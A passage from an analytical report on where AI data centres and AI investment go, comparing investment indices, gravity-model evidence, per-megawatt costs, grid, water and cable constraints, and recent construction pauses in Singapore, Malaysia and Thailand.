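| South Korea | 83.6 | 5 | 21 |
| Singapore | 80.7 | 12 | Outside the top ten |
| France | 80.6 | 13 | 69 |

Of the ten countries with the highest index scores, only the United States and South Korea were among the ten largest hosts. France scored seven points lower than the United States but received more than twice as much investment. Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia all ranked outside the top twenty, but each received more than Japan, the United Kingdom or Germany.

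Countries that scored high on the index were much more likely to host large foreign projects. Six of the ten largest hosts (France, the United States, South Korea, Spain, Italy and Norway) were among the twenty highest scorers, and only four came from the other 173 countries. GDP per person might have predicted this as well, since the first edition found that the two rise together. Among countries that a developer would seriously consider, the score barely helps predict which one will get the investment. The dollar figures also leave out domestic projects, and one campus makes up most of the French total.

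### Gravity models

The AIIPI looks at each country alone. Economists who study trade usually look at pairs of countries, and their standard tool is the gravity model, named after Newton's law. It predicts that the flow between two countries rises with the size of both economies and falls with the distance between them:

flow = C × (GDP₁^a × GDP₂^b) ÷ distance^c

C is a constant, and researchers estimate the exponents a, b and c from data. If all three were 1, doubling either economy would double the flow and doubling the distance would halve it. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so researchers can estimate it with ordinary regression. Later versions also account for how remote each country is from other countries, because Australia and New Zealand trade more with each other than they would if either had a large neighbour.

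Steinert (2025) applied the model to AI in *Determinants of AI Collaborations, Patents, and Investments*, a master's thesis at the Nova School of Business and Economics in Portugal. The investment data cover 106 countries from 2013 to 2022 and come from the same Georgetown tracker as the AIIPI's deals, so the two studies can't count as independent confirmation of each other. The data include venture capital, private equity and acquisitions, and exclude listed companies, loans and grants. Neither study covers data centres that companies build for themselves.

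Steinert found that a 1% larger economy went with 0.53% more investment, so a country with twice the GDP would have about 44% more. The exponent for distance was only 0.08, which implies that doubling the distance between two countries goes with about 5% less investment, compared with 14% fewer jointly written research papers. This suggests that being far from the United States is only a small disadvantage for an emerging market seeking AI investment.

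The level of development mattered more. Steinert added the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and income on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimated a coefficient of 3.10. If the model uses the logarithm of investment, as the thesis describes, this implies about 36% more investment for a rise of 0.1, roughly the gap between India and Brazil. Steinert instead interprets the coefficient as 3.10% more investment for a one-unit rise, which would be a tiny effect because one unit is the whole scale.

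Most of that effect seems to come from the investor's country. For outgoing investment, the coefficient was 3.95 for the investor's country and 2.13 for the recipient's. But when Steinert restated the results in standard deviations, the recipient's effect was −0.02, practically zero. The thesis does not reconcile the two recipient figures, which are the ones that matter for explaining why some emerging markets attract money.

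The model accounts for only about 30% of the variation in investment, compared with 54% for joint research papers. Its 11,310 yearly observations cover about 1,100 pairs of countries a year, out of the 5,565 pairs that 106 countries can form, so pairs with no deals seem to be largely missing. The sample can help explain why one recipient gets more than another, but not why many countries get nothing from most investors.

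Countries in the lowest of the UN's four development groups received $19 million of AI investment over the decade, about as much as a start-up in a rich country might raise in one round. The next group up received $28.9 billion, 88% of it from the most developed group. The most developed countries received $340 billion, 97% of it from one another.

### Other readiness indices

The two best-known alternatives to the AIIPI were designed to measure readiness for AI, not to explain investment. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how ready governments are to use AI, with scores for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Both mostly average their indicators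 with equal weights.

In the first AIIPI paper, Addo and colleagues calculated how closely the three indices correlate, where 1 is perfect agreement. The IMF and Oxford Insights indices correlated at 0.94 with each other, and the AIIPI correlated at 0.83 with the IMF index and 0.84 with the Oxford Insights index. Addo and colleagues treat this as support for the AIIPI. But all three indices draw on telecommunications, education and the quality of government, which improve together as countries get richer, so the agreement mostly reflects their similar inputs.

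Indices that use other measures rank countries very differently. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked India third in the world, behind the United States and China, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks 3rd in AI Competitiveness* (2026). The AIIPI ranks India 28th and China 19th. India has a very large pool of engineers and a lot of AI activity, but its connectivity and public services are weaker on average than those of most countries above it on the AIIPI.

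None of the three AIIPI papers tests whether countries with high scores in one year went on to attract more investment in later years. Ten-fold cross-validation doesn't test this because it holds out some countries, not later years. No such test seems to have been published for the IMF or Oxford Insights indices either. A researcher could easily run one by checking whether scores from the 2024 edition predict the deals and dollars of 2025 and 2026 better than a simple forecast that each country will keep its share of investment from the year before.

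## What does the same data centre cost in different countries?

One megawatt of AI computing costs about $9.6 million a year to own and run in the United States. Chips and servers account for nearly four-fifths of that, and they cost about the same everywhere. The biggest differences between countries come from the cost of capital, import duties and the time it takes to get electricity to a site. Electricity prices usually matter less, though policy debates tend to emphasize them.

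### The yearly cost of a megawatt

An owner pays for chips once and uses them for years, so the purchase price has to become a yearly cost before anyone can compare it with an electricity bill. The standard tool is the annuity formula:

yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the number of years of use. A payment due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t of the same payment today, so n equal yearly payments are together worth (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r times one payment. Setting that sum equal to the price and solving for the payment gives the formula. For $30 million of chips used over five years at 8%, the yearly cost is 30 × 0.2505, or $7.51 million. If capital were free, it would be $6 million.

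The $30 million comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI infrastructure. It estimates that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. A separate Epoch AI cost model uses an American electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. In that model, servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. One megawatt of servers therefore uses 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14, or about 7,090 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.

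The other inputs are assumptions: an 8% cost of capital, five years of use for the chips, twenty for the site, and one employee per megawatt at $100,000 a year, which is probably generous.

| Item | Purchase price ($ million) | Yearly cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 30 | 7.51 | 78% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 14 | 1.43 | 15% |
| Electricity | – | 0.59 | 6% |
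| Staff | – | 0.10 | 1% |
| **Total** | | **9.63** | |

Repaying the two purchases accounts for $6.7 million of the yearly cost. The return to lenders and shareholders adds $2.2 million, almost four times the electricity bill. Epoch AI's total is lower, at $8.5 million per megawatt, so its cost model must use somewhat lower purchase prices.

Other estimates of the electricity share are slightly higher. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts electricity at $105,000 a year for one of Nvidia's standard racks of 72 AI chips. Each rack draws about 130 kilowatts, so a megawatt of racks would use about $0.8 million of electricity a year, or 8% of the total. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that a chip costs 78 cents an hour to run, including 8 cents for power but excluding the building and the return on capital.

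### What varies between countries

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Effect on yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Cost of capital of 12% instead of 8% | +1.26 |
| 10% import duty on chips and servers | +0.75 |
| Site built for $10 million instead of $14 million | −0.41 |
| Electricity at 5 cents instead of 10 cents | −0.35 |
| Wages at a quarter of the American level | −0.08 |

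A site that ran at full power all year and used more energy for cooling, as it might in a hot climate, could use 11,388 MWh. The same cut in the electricity price would then save $0.57 million, which still would not cover the extra $1.26 million from the higher cost of capital. Even free electricity would offset less than half of that extra cost, compared with paying the American price.

Suppose that in one country electricity costs 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, the site costs $10 million to build and wages are a quarter of American levels, but investors require a 12% return because they consider the country riskier.

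| Yearly cost ($ million) | United States, 8% | Cheaper country, 12% | Cheaper country, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 7.51 | 8.32 | 7.51 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Electricity | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Staff | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | **9.63** | **9.97** | **8.84** |

The cheaper country ends up about 3.5% more expensive than the United States, and a 10% import duty would widen the gap to 12%. It would match the US cost if its cost of capital were about 10.8%, so its advantages together offset just under three percentage points of extra financing cost. An investor who could finance the site at 8%, as in the last column, would spend 8% less than in the United States. A hyperscaler spending its own cash can therefore save money by building there, even when the same site is too expensive for a local developer borrowing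 from local banks.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in a worldwide model of where to put data centres. The model uses the annuity formula with two kinds of financing. A local investor pays the country's own average cost of capital, while a multinational pays an international rate for AI investment plus a country risk premium, the extra return investors require in a riskier country. Before comparing electricity prices, the model excludes places where capital costs more than a project is likely to earn. Most of these are in Eastern Europe, West Asia, North Africa and the south of Latin America.

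Building costs differ less between countries than wages would suggest. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the British consultancy Turner & Townsend, gives the 2025 cost per watt for Atlanta and Lagos. *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) reports the consultancy's figures for four Asian cities, and iAfrica gives the one for Nairobi. All the figures are for ordinary air-cooled centres and exclude servers. In the United States, the liquid cooling that dense AI racks need adds 7–10% to the cost.

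| City | Building cost ($ per watt) | Yearly cost per megawatt at 8% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 14.53 | 1.48 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 11.37 | 1.16 |
| Jakarta | 11.21 | 1.14 |
| Lagos | 10.50 | 1.07 |
| Atlanta | 9.90 | 1.01 |
| Nairobi | 9.74 | 0.99 |
| Shanghai | 6.12 | 0.62 |

A data centre costs less to build in Atlanta than in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Lagos, despite Atlanta's much higher wages. In a liquid-cooled centre, mechanical and electrical systems make up 81% of the construction cost, and many countries import much of that equipment. China manufactures it on a large scale, which helps to explain Shanghai's low construction cost. Lagos fell from the seventh most expensive city in the previous year's index to 27th as local suppliers gained experience, so the first data centres in a new market may cost more than later ones.

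Construction costs have changed since then. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reported the American rise in November, citing Turner & Townsend. CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026) gives the consultancy's latest average for the Middle East as $9.93 per watt, lower than in Europe, Asia and North America. But a 13% rise on a $14 million site adds less than $0.2 million a year, or about 2% of the total.

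### When cheap electricity could decide

Electricity is a small part of the total cost because AI chips are expensive and become commercially obsolete within a few years. If chips were cheaper or stayed useful for longer, electricity's share would grow. The table keeps the American electricity price and varies the assumptions about chips.

| Case | Total yearly cost ($ million) | Electricity's share |
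|---|---|---|
| Chips at $30 million, used for 5 years | 9.63 | 6% |
| Chips at $30 million, used for 7 years | 7.88 | 8% |
| Chips at $10 million, used for 5 years | 4.62 | 13% |
| Chips at $10 million, used for 10 years | 3.61 | 16% |
| No chips, because tenants bring their own | 2.12 | 28% |

Longer hardware life alone raises electricity's share of the cost only slightly, although it cuts the total substantially. Epoch AI's model puts the annual cost of a one-gigawatt centre at about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Chips would also have to be much cheaper before cheap power became a strong reason for a buyer to choose a country. For an owner whose chips are already paid off, electricity is one of the main costs of keeping them running.

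The last row describes colocation, in which an operator rents out space, power and cooling and the tenants supply the servers. The consultancy McKinsey compared the lifetime cost of a 100-megawatt colocation site in five countries. It ranged from about $200 per MWh of electricity used in China's big cities to nearly $380 in London, and electricity prices accounted for almost 60% of that gap. At 7,090 MWh a year, the gap would come to about $1.3 million per megawatt a year, roughly as much as the four extra points on the cost of capital. Differences in site costs can therefore matter even to a tenant who owns the chips, if the landlord passes them on.

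Very expensive power has a similar effect. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, puts British industrial electricity at about three times the American price. That would raise electricity's share in the example to 16%. Inefficient chips also raise the share because they use more electricity for the same computing. McKinsey gives China as an example, since export controls keep out the best chips.

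### What a year of waiting costs

A site earns nothing until it has power, and the delay costs more if the chips have already arrived. Suppose the owner in the example buys the $30 million of chips and they sit in a warehouse for a year. Investors still require their 8% return, so the sum to recover grows to $32.4 million. The chips also have only four years of use left, because newer chips reduce what customers will pay for older ones. Their yearly cost therefore rises from $7.51 million to $9.78 million. The extra $2.27 million a year is almost four times the electricity bill.

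Developers usually avoid this by having the chips delivered last. A year's delay then ties up at most the $14 million spent on the site, and at 8% that delay costs about $1.1 million. The larger loss is the profit the centre would have made. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt centre earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, or about $2 million per megawatt, compared with a monthly cost of $0.8 million per megawatt in the example.

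They modelled the same 100-megawatt centre in ten countries, including India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The model adds up costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus an estimate of what the centre is worth afterwards, and converts everything to present value. An American centre comes out at about $10 billion. These changes would reduce that value:

| Change to the American centre | Loss of value ($ million) |
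|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Doubling of the electricity price | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |

A one-year delay reduces the data centre's value by 5.5%, close to what discounting alone would produce. At the model's 6% cost of capital after inflation, money that arrives a year late is worth 5.7% less (1 − 1/1.06). At 12%, it would be worth 10.7% less. A higher cost of capital therefore raises both the yearly cost of the chips and the loss from each year of delay.

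The model's ranking of countries mostly follows how quickly they can bring a data centre into operation. The Emirates came first, with a value 3.5% above that of the United States. Projects there take an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation, before allowing for the 2026 war. The United States came second at 24 months, while South Korea took 40 months and Germany, which came last, took 42. India ranked fifth despite low construction and labour costs, and would move up to second if its projects took a year less.

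These rankings are much less certain than they look. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. They also assume that a large technology company finances every centre with its own cash at a single rate, which suits Google better than a local developer. A model with country risk premiums might rank India lower. They assume the same revenue in every country, though they found that cloud companies charged 23% more for older chips in South Korea. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a centre's value, more than twice the Emirates' advantage, so customers willing to pay more could make up for a slow grid.

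### Speed against energy cost in the United States

A study from November 2026 puts a price on waiting and adds it to the cost of energy. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled a centre with 100,000 AI chips at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. They calculated its hourly electricity demand, including cooling for the local climate, and compared four ways of meeting it:

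- a connection to the public grid, which takes 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state
- an on-site gas plant with diesel backup, which takes about four years because of a shortage of turbines
- solar panels and batteries wired for alternating current, like the grid, which take two years
- solar panels and batteries wired for direct current, which also take two years

Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so the last design avoids converting power back and forth. It cut energy costs by an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the alternating-current version.

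The comparison starts from the levelized cost of energy, which is a power system's discounted lifetime cost divided by the discounted energy it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues added the value of the computing lost before the power comes on. They valued each chip-hour at $2.40, the market rent for Nvidia's H100 chip, reasoning that an owner could always rent the chip out for that much. A year of waiting for 100,000 chips then costs 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion.

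On energy cost alone, the grid was usually cheapest. With the value of lost computing included, direct-current solar was cheapest at 85% of locations and the grid at the other 15%. When Newkirk and colleagues assumed that gas plants could open in three years, solar was still cheapest at 55% of locations, with gas cheapest at 35% and the grid at 9%.

In the study's Texas figures, solar power with batteries costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Permian Basin in West Texas, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. The centre uses roughly 900 million kilowatt-hours a year, so solar would cost about $190 million a year more. Opening one year earlier would cover about eleven years of that difference, before discounting. A power system lasts longer than that, so in East Texas, where a grid connection takes three years, grid power is the better choice. Where the connection takes four or five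 years, opening early is worth two or three times as much.

The weak point is the $2.40, which is a fair measure of the loss only if the chips are already sitting idle. A developer who can postpone buying them loses only the rent minus the cost of owning them. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts depreciation and maintenance at about 70 cents an hour, and if that also held for the H100, the loss would be about $1.70. Solar and the grid break even at a chip-hour value of $1.61 in the median location, so solar would beat the grid in only slightly more than half of locations. Some other assumptions in this comparison favour the grid, such as leaving out the cost of new substations and lines.

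### What may not carry over to emerging markets

Newkirk and colleagues used a discount rate of 7%. A solar plant costs a lot to build and very little to run, so its cost depends heavily on that rate, and varying it between 3% and 12% changed the energy cost by 27–43%. In a country where investors require a 12% return, the fast option would be considerably more expensive than in the study. But the computing lost while waiting for the grid would cost about as much, so a long wait could still justify the solar plant.

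Solar power can be expensive for a data centre even in a sunny place, because the system has to carry the centre through the longest cloudy spell. The study's costs followed the worst five days of the year much more closely than annual sunshine. Two American sites get nearly the same yearly sunlight, but the cost was 21 cents at one and 61 cents at the other because the second is prone to fog. A tropical country with a long monsoon might need far more batteries than you would expect from its annual sunshine, while a desert state in the Gulf might need fewer.

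Construction times may differ even more. The two-year estimate for solar assumes that developers can quickly get the hundreds or thousands of acres a large site needs, and that panels and batteries arrive on time. An on-site plant may be no faster than the grid where landowners' claims take years to settle, and it saves little time where the state has spare power and can approve a connection quickly. If a country's buyers are waiting for an American export licence, getting power sooner won't speed up the delivery of chips.

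The value of a chip-hour also depends on having someone to use it. A hyperscaler can fill a new centre in India or Brazil with training work for its own models, so each month of delay costs it about as much there as in Texas. A local company that has to find its own customers may have a half-empty centre for the first year, so it gains less from opening early, and a lower electricity bill matters more to it.

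## How do electricity supply, water and data cables limit the choice of country?

Electricity limits the choice of country most, because a large data centre can use as much power as a city. Water and undersea cables rule out fewer countries, because operators can overcome most water shortages by spending more, and much AI work can run far from its users. Some governments have also slowed construction after developers asked for more power and water than local networks could supply.

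### What a data centre needs from a grid

The grid needs spare generation. Planners measure it by the reserve margin, which is spare capacity at peak demand divided by that demand. A country with 12 gigawatts (GW) of dependable plant and a peak of 10 GW has a margin of 20%. Adding a 1 GW data-centre campus cuts the margin to 9%, below the 15% minimum that planners commonly want.

The site also needs a high-voltage connection, with its own substation and preferably two separate lines. Getting this connection is often the slowest part of the project. Developers can build a large data centre in one or two years, according to Qu and colleagues, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. A region can therefore have surplus power that a data centre cannot use. In 2025 Brazil's grid operator was often ordering wind farms in the north-east to cut their output. It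 still refused at first to connect a campus planned for ByteDance in the north-eastern state of Ceará, because it feared the campus would make the grid unstable, but it later approved the connection.

Developers also want a contract that fixes the supply and price of electricity for ten years or more. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes about 40% of all corporate power deals to technology companies. Not every country allows such deals. In Indonesia, the state utility is generally the only company that may sell power to customers on its network. In 2024, Thailand approved a trial that lets data centres buy up to 2 GW directly from renewable generators.

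### Spare capacity, outages and waiting times

The figures below are approximate, mostly for 2024, and come from national grid companies and regulators, which don't all count in the same way.

| Place | Installed capacity (GW) | Record peak (GW) | Average customer's outages in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | 17 | 11 | 1 minute |
| South Korea | 150 | 97 | 9 minutes |
| Peninsular Malaysia | 27 | 20 | 45 minutes |
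| Brazil | 210 | 105 | 10 hours |
| India (cities) | 460 | 250 | 220 hours |
| Nigeria | 13 | 6 | Repeated collapses of the whole grid |

Brazil and India seem to have the most spare capacity, but much of it is solar, wind or hydropower, which may produce little when demand peaks. Nigeria's plants could in theory supply twice its record peak demand, but gas shortages, broken equipment and weak power lines keep most of that power from customers. The capacity and peak figures for India cover the whole country.

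The outage figures are averages for all customers, most of whom are on local low-voltage lines. A data centre on a transmission line should lose power less often, and it has batteries and generators for when it does. Running on diesel for 220 hours a year at 30 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $50,000 per megawatt, or half a percent of the yearly cost calculated earlier for an American site. Developers can therefore handle ordinary outages by buying more backup equipment, but on a grid like Nigeria's they have to build a power station.

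Waiting times are harder to compare, because some sources count only the wait for a connection and others count the whole project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who count the whole project, give 22 months for the Emirates and 40 for South Korea. Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, says its fast track for data centres cuts the wait for a connection from three or four years to about one. In the established hubs, Qu and colleagues cite waits of five to seven years in Northern Virginia and more than a decade in Britain.

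Those queues are an opportunity for emerging markets. Free Press Journal's *Emerging Market Data Centre Pipeline Doubles Current Global Capacity* reports an estimate by S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, that planned data centres in emerging markets have nearly twice the capacity now operating worldwide. S&P expects completion rates to vary widely and to be highest in countries with reliable grids and clear permitting. Data-centre growth is already straining India's power network.

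### The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook

Data centres used an estimated 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November 2026, projects roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies.

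The IEA also counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 GW, according to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is roughly Britain's peak demand, and an average of more than half a gigawatt per site. Running at full power all year, the sites would use about 440 TWh. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the grid now supplies at its peak, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. Developers are unlikely to build all of them.

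The IEA also reports shortages of gas turbines and transformers, and planning offices that cannot keep up with applications. A utility in Kenya or Vietnam competes with utilities in Texas for the same transformers, so a country that waits for investors to arrive before expanding its grid may be years too late.

Grids could connect some waiting projects without new transmission lines. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide. The agency estimates that grids could take up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term with better equipment on existing lines and more flexible rules. A government can change connection rules faster than it can build a transmission line. For example, it might let a data centre connect if the data centre agrees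 to cut its use during the few hours a year when the grid is full.

### Why distance matters more for answering users

Training an AI model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the chips have to be close to one another, but they can be far from the model's developers and users. The training data only has to be sent to them once. Sixty terabytes, enough for roughly fifteen trillion words or word fragments, would take about 80 minutes to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. A developer can therefore train a model wherever power is available and send the finished model abroad.

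Answering requests is different, because every request and reply has to make the journey while the user waits. Qu and colleagues calculate the delay as

delay = 0.010 × 1.2 × distance + 5

with the delay in milliseconds and the distance in kilometres. Light in glass fibre takes about 0.010 milliseconds to cover a kilometre and return, cables run about 1.2 times as far as a straight line, and the computer at the other end needs 5 milliseconds to process the request. They set a limit of 100 milliseconds, based on international recommendations for interactive services. The greatest allowed distance is then (100 − 5) ÷ 0.012, or about 7,900 km.

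| Data centre and users | Straight-line distance (km) | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai and Singapore | 3,900 | 52 |
| Dubai and Frankfurt | 4,800 | 63 |
| São Paulo and Miami | 6,600 | 84 |
| Nairobi and London | 6,800 | 87 |
| São Paulo and Frankfurt | 9,800 | 123 |
| Johor and Los Angeles | 14,100 | 174 |

By this measure Dubai can serve Europe, but Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can't serve California. The factor of 1.2 is optimistic for some routes. Undersea cables from the Gulf to Europe go around the Arabian Peninsula and through the Red Sea. If that path were twice as long as the straight line, the delay between Dubai and Frankfurt would be just over 100 milliseconds.

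The limit is also stricter than many AI services need. A chatbot may take several seconds to write its answer, so an extra tenth of a second hardly matters. Delay matters more in live voice conversation. It also matters more for an AI agent that contacts a distant computer hundreds of times during one task, because the delays add up. As a larger share of computing goes to long reasoning tasks, distance should exclude fewer countries.

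### Undersea cables and landing points

Nearly all data between continents travels through undersea cables, which come ashore at landing stations. Singapore, Mumbai and Fortaleza in north-eastern Brazil each have many, so data centres near them can choose among competing cable owners and reach several regions directly. A landlocked country such as Paraguay has to send its traffic through a neighbouring country first, which adds cost and makes it dependent on that country's networks.

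Cable capacity is rarely a problem for text. A reply of a thousand word fragments is about four kilobytes, so a 100-gigabit link could carry roughly three million replies a second. Video needs far more capacity. Qu and colleagues note that companies use only about half the capacity of existing undersea cables, though a few routes, such as the ARCOS ring around the Caribbean, could fill up if AI services sent a lot of images and video.

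Reliable internet service depends on having several separate cable routes. In March 2024, damage to four cables off Côte d'Ivoire slowed or cut internet service in about a dozen African countries. A foreign customer is unlikely to rely on a data centre that one accident could disconnect. Linking a site to existing fibre costs little. Qu and colleagues put the cost at no more than $0.18 per watt of computing capacity, even in the poorly connected parts of West Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where it is highest. That is less than 2% of what the building costs in Lagos or Nairobi.

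### Water for cooling

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove it. Each litre carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour. A data centre with 100 megawatts of servers running at 71% of full power would need about 2.6 million litres a day if it removed all its heat this way, roughly the household use of 13,000 people at 200 litres each.

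Closed-loop cooling circulates the same water and releases the heat through radiators or chillers. It uses very little water but usually more electricity than evaporative cooling. The choice between them is harder in the tropics, because humid air absorbs less water and chillers use more electricity when it is hot outside.

S&P names water and energy as main risks for data centres in emerging markets. It expects operators in the driest parts of the Middle East to turn to closed-loop cooling and solar-powered desalination. Desalination adds little to a data centre's electricity demand, since making 2.6 million litres of fresh water from seawater takes about 9 megawatt-hours and the data centre would use about 1,900 in the same day. A rich coastal state with plenty of power can therefore overcome a water shortage that might stop a project in an inland town, where the data centre would draw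 on the same reservoir as farms and households.

On-site power stations can increase a data centre's demand for water. In Qu and colleagues' model, water constraints raise construction costs by up to $1.50 per watt in West Asia when data centres generate their own electricity. An operator that builds its own plant to avoid a weak grid may then run short of water.

### Two studies of where data centres will go

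In October 2026, Qu and colleagues modelled what would happen if companies placed new data centres where power is plentiful and sent the data there, rather than extending grids around existing hubs. The model covers 149 countries and chooses sites for 2030 by minimising cost and the amount of capacity still waiting for a connection. It includes transmission lines, gas pipelines, fibre networks, water and land, and they ran it for 36 combinations of AI growth and climate policy. About 12% of the work can go anywhere in the world, 5% has to stay near the user, and the rest can go anywhere within the 100-millisecond limit.

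If companies stay near the existing hubs, 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity would still be waiting for power in 2030, even after grid expansion and on-site generation. Moving the computing away from these hubs would bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity into operation. It would also cut energy costs by 17–20% and, in the low-growth scenario, construction costs from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt. Construction costs fall this much because the comparison is with data centres that build their own power plants beside crowded hubs. The energy saving matters less to an investor, since a 20% cut in the electricity bill lowers the yearly cost of an AI data centre by little more than 1%.

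Most of the capacity that moves comes from the United States and Europe, and Canada takes the largest share. Its share falls from 47% in the low-growth scenario to 29% in the high-growth one, as the best sites fill up and more capacity goes elsewhere, including the Middle East. If the model is right, emerging markets gain most when AI demand grows quickly.

The model is less reliable for those countries than for rich ones. It maps the internal grids of 24 large markets, including India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, and treats each of the others as a single point. In the model, power in Malaysia, Thailand or the Emirates can therefore reach any site without passing through a crowded line, which may be part of why the Arabian Peninsula looks attractive. The model also leaves out energy security, data security and export licences for chips. When Qu and colleagues halved the delay limit to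 50 milliseconds, the share of capacity still waiting rose by only about three percentage points.

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (April 2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict where Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple will build data centers. They collected company reports, government documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025, and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, predict where each company would expand. A region scored higher if the documents mentioned it often and in a positive tone. More than 90% of the projected AI computing capacity was in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

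That figure is weak evidence that emerging markets are losing out, because the Asia-Pacific region includes Malaysia and other emerging markets, and Chen and colleagues do not give the emerging markets' share separately. The study also covers only six companies, all American, so it leaves out ByteDance's campus in Brazil and projects by Gulf state companies and by specialist operators that rent out space. A place that companies seldom discuss in public would score low even if they were buying land there.

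Chen and colleagues forecast that the six companies' electricity use will rise from 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. They assume that use at existing sites grows by 10% a year, which alone brings the total to 209 TWh, and they allocate that growth according to where the companies' data centres already are. At least 70% of the forecast use in 2030 therefore follows the current distribution of data centres.

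A useful measure of strain on a grid is data centres' electricity use divided by the region's total supply, with anything above 0.25 treated as a warning. Ireland is projected to come close to 0.5 in 2030, while Texas and Japan stay below 0.1. For Malaysia, *AI Infrastructure Gaps Slow ASEAN's $30B Data Center Boom* (Blake, 2026) reports a projected rise in data-centre use from 9 TWh in 2024 to 68 TWh in 2030. The country generates roughly 200 TWh a year. Even if it added enough supply to cover the whole increase, data centres would use about 26% of its electricity, just above the warning level.

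### Pauses and limits set by governments

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when the industry was using about 7% of the country's electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 and has rationed capacity since. In 2023 it chose four applicants, partly for their energy efficiency, and gave them about 80 megawatts in total. A year later it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more. Operators that could not build in Singapore looked across the strait to Johor, and this helped start Malaysia's data-centre boom.

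Malaysia has since set its own limits, mainly over water. In November 2025, Johor officials said the state had stopped approving data centres in the two lowest reliability classes because of their heavy water use. Most of the large sites that hyperscalers want are in higher classes, so the rule blocks smaller projects but not the biggest investors. A new electricity tariff also raised the price for many large users in July 2025. Neither measure is a national pause, but projected demand suggests that Malaysia may have to ration connections as Singapore did.

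Thailand's restrictions are broader. In September 2026 the authorities moved to halt construction of 49 data centres, more than the country had running (Stan, 2026, *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running*). A complaint in Bangkok had revealed that developers could get data centres permitted as warehouses, and the government promised new rules by October. Some of the sites were in residential neighbourhoods (Saiyasombut, 2026, *Thailand suspends construction of 49 data centres amid safety, environmental concerns*). Officials also put off decisions on 117 other applications, according to BriefTea's *Thailand freezes 49 datacentre builds and 117 approvals*, a summary of a Guardian report. Together, these make up the 166 projects on hold reported in *Thailand wants more from its data center boom* (Udinmwen, 2026).

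The halt was weaker than those headlines suggested. In November, EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* quoted a senior planning official as saying that the government had only asked developers to cooperate. The article also reported that three approved projects were worth 913 billion baht, or about $27 billion. That is three times the value of the foreign data centres that UNCTAD counted in Thailand in the first nine months of 2025, so the government hasn't turned away large investors.

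Thailand's pause came despite about 50 GW of generating capacity against a record peak demand of about 37 GW. The concerns were about local power lines, water and the siting of buildings, which a national reserve margin doesn't measure. An investor comparing countries would need to check the substation and water supply at each site, and whether complaints from neighbours could overturn the permit.

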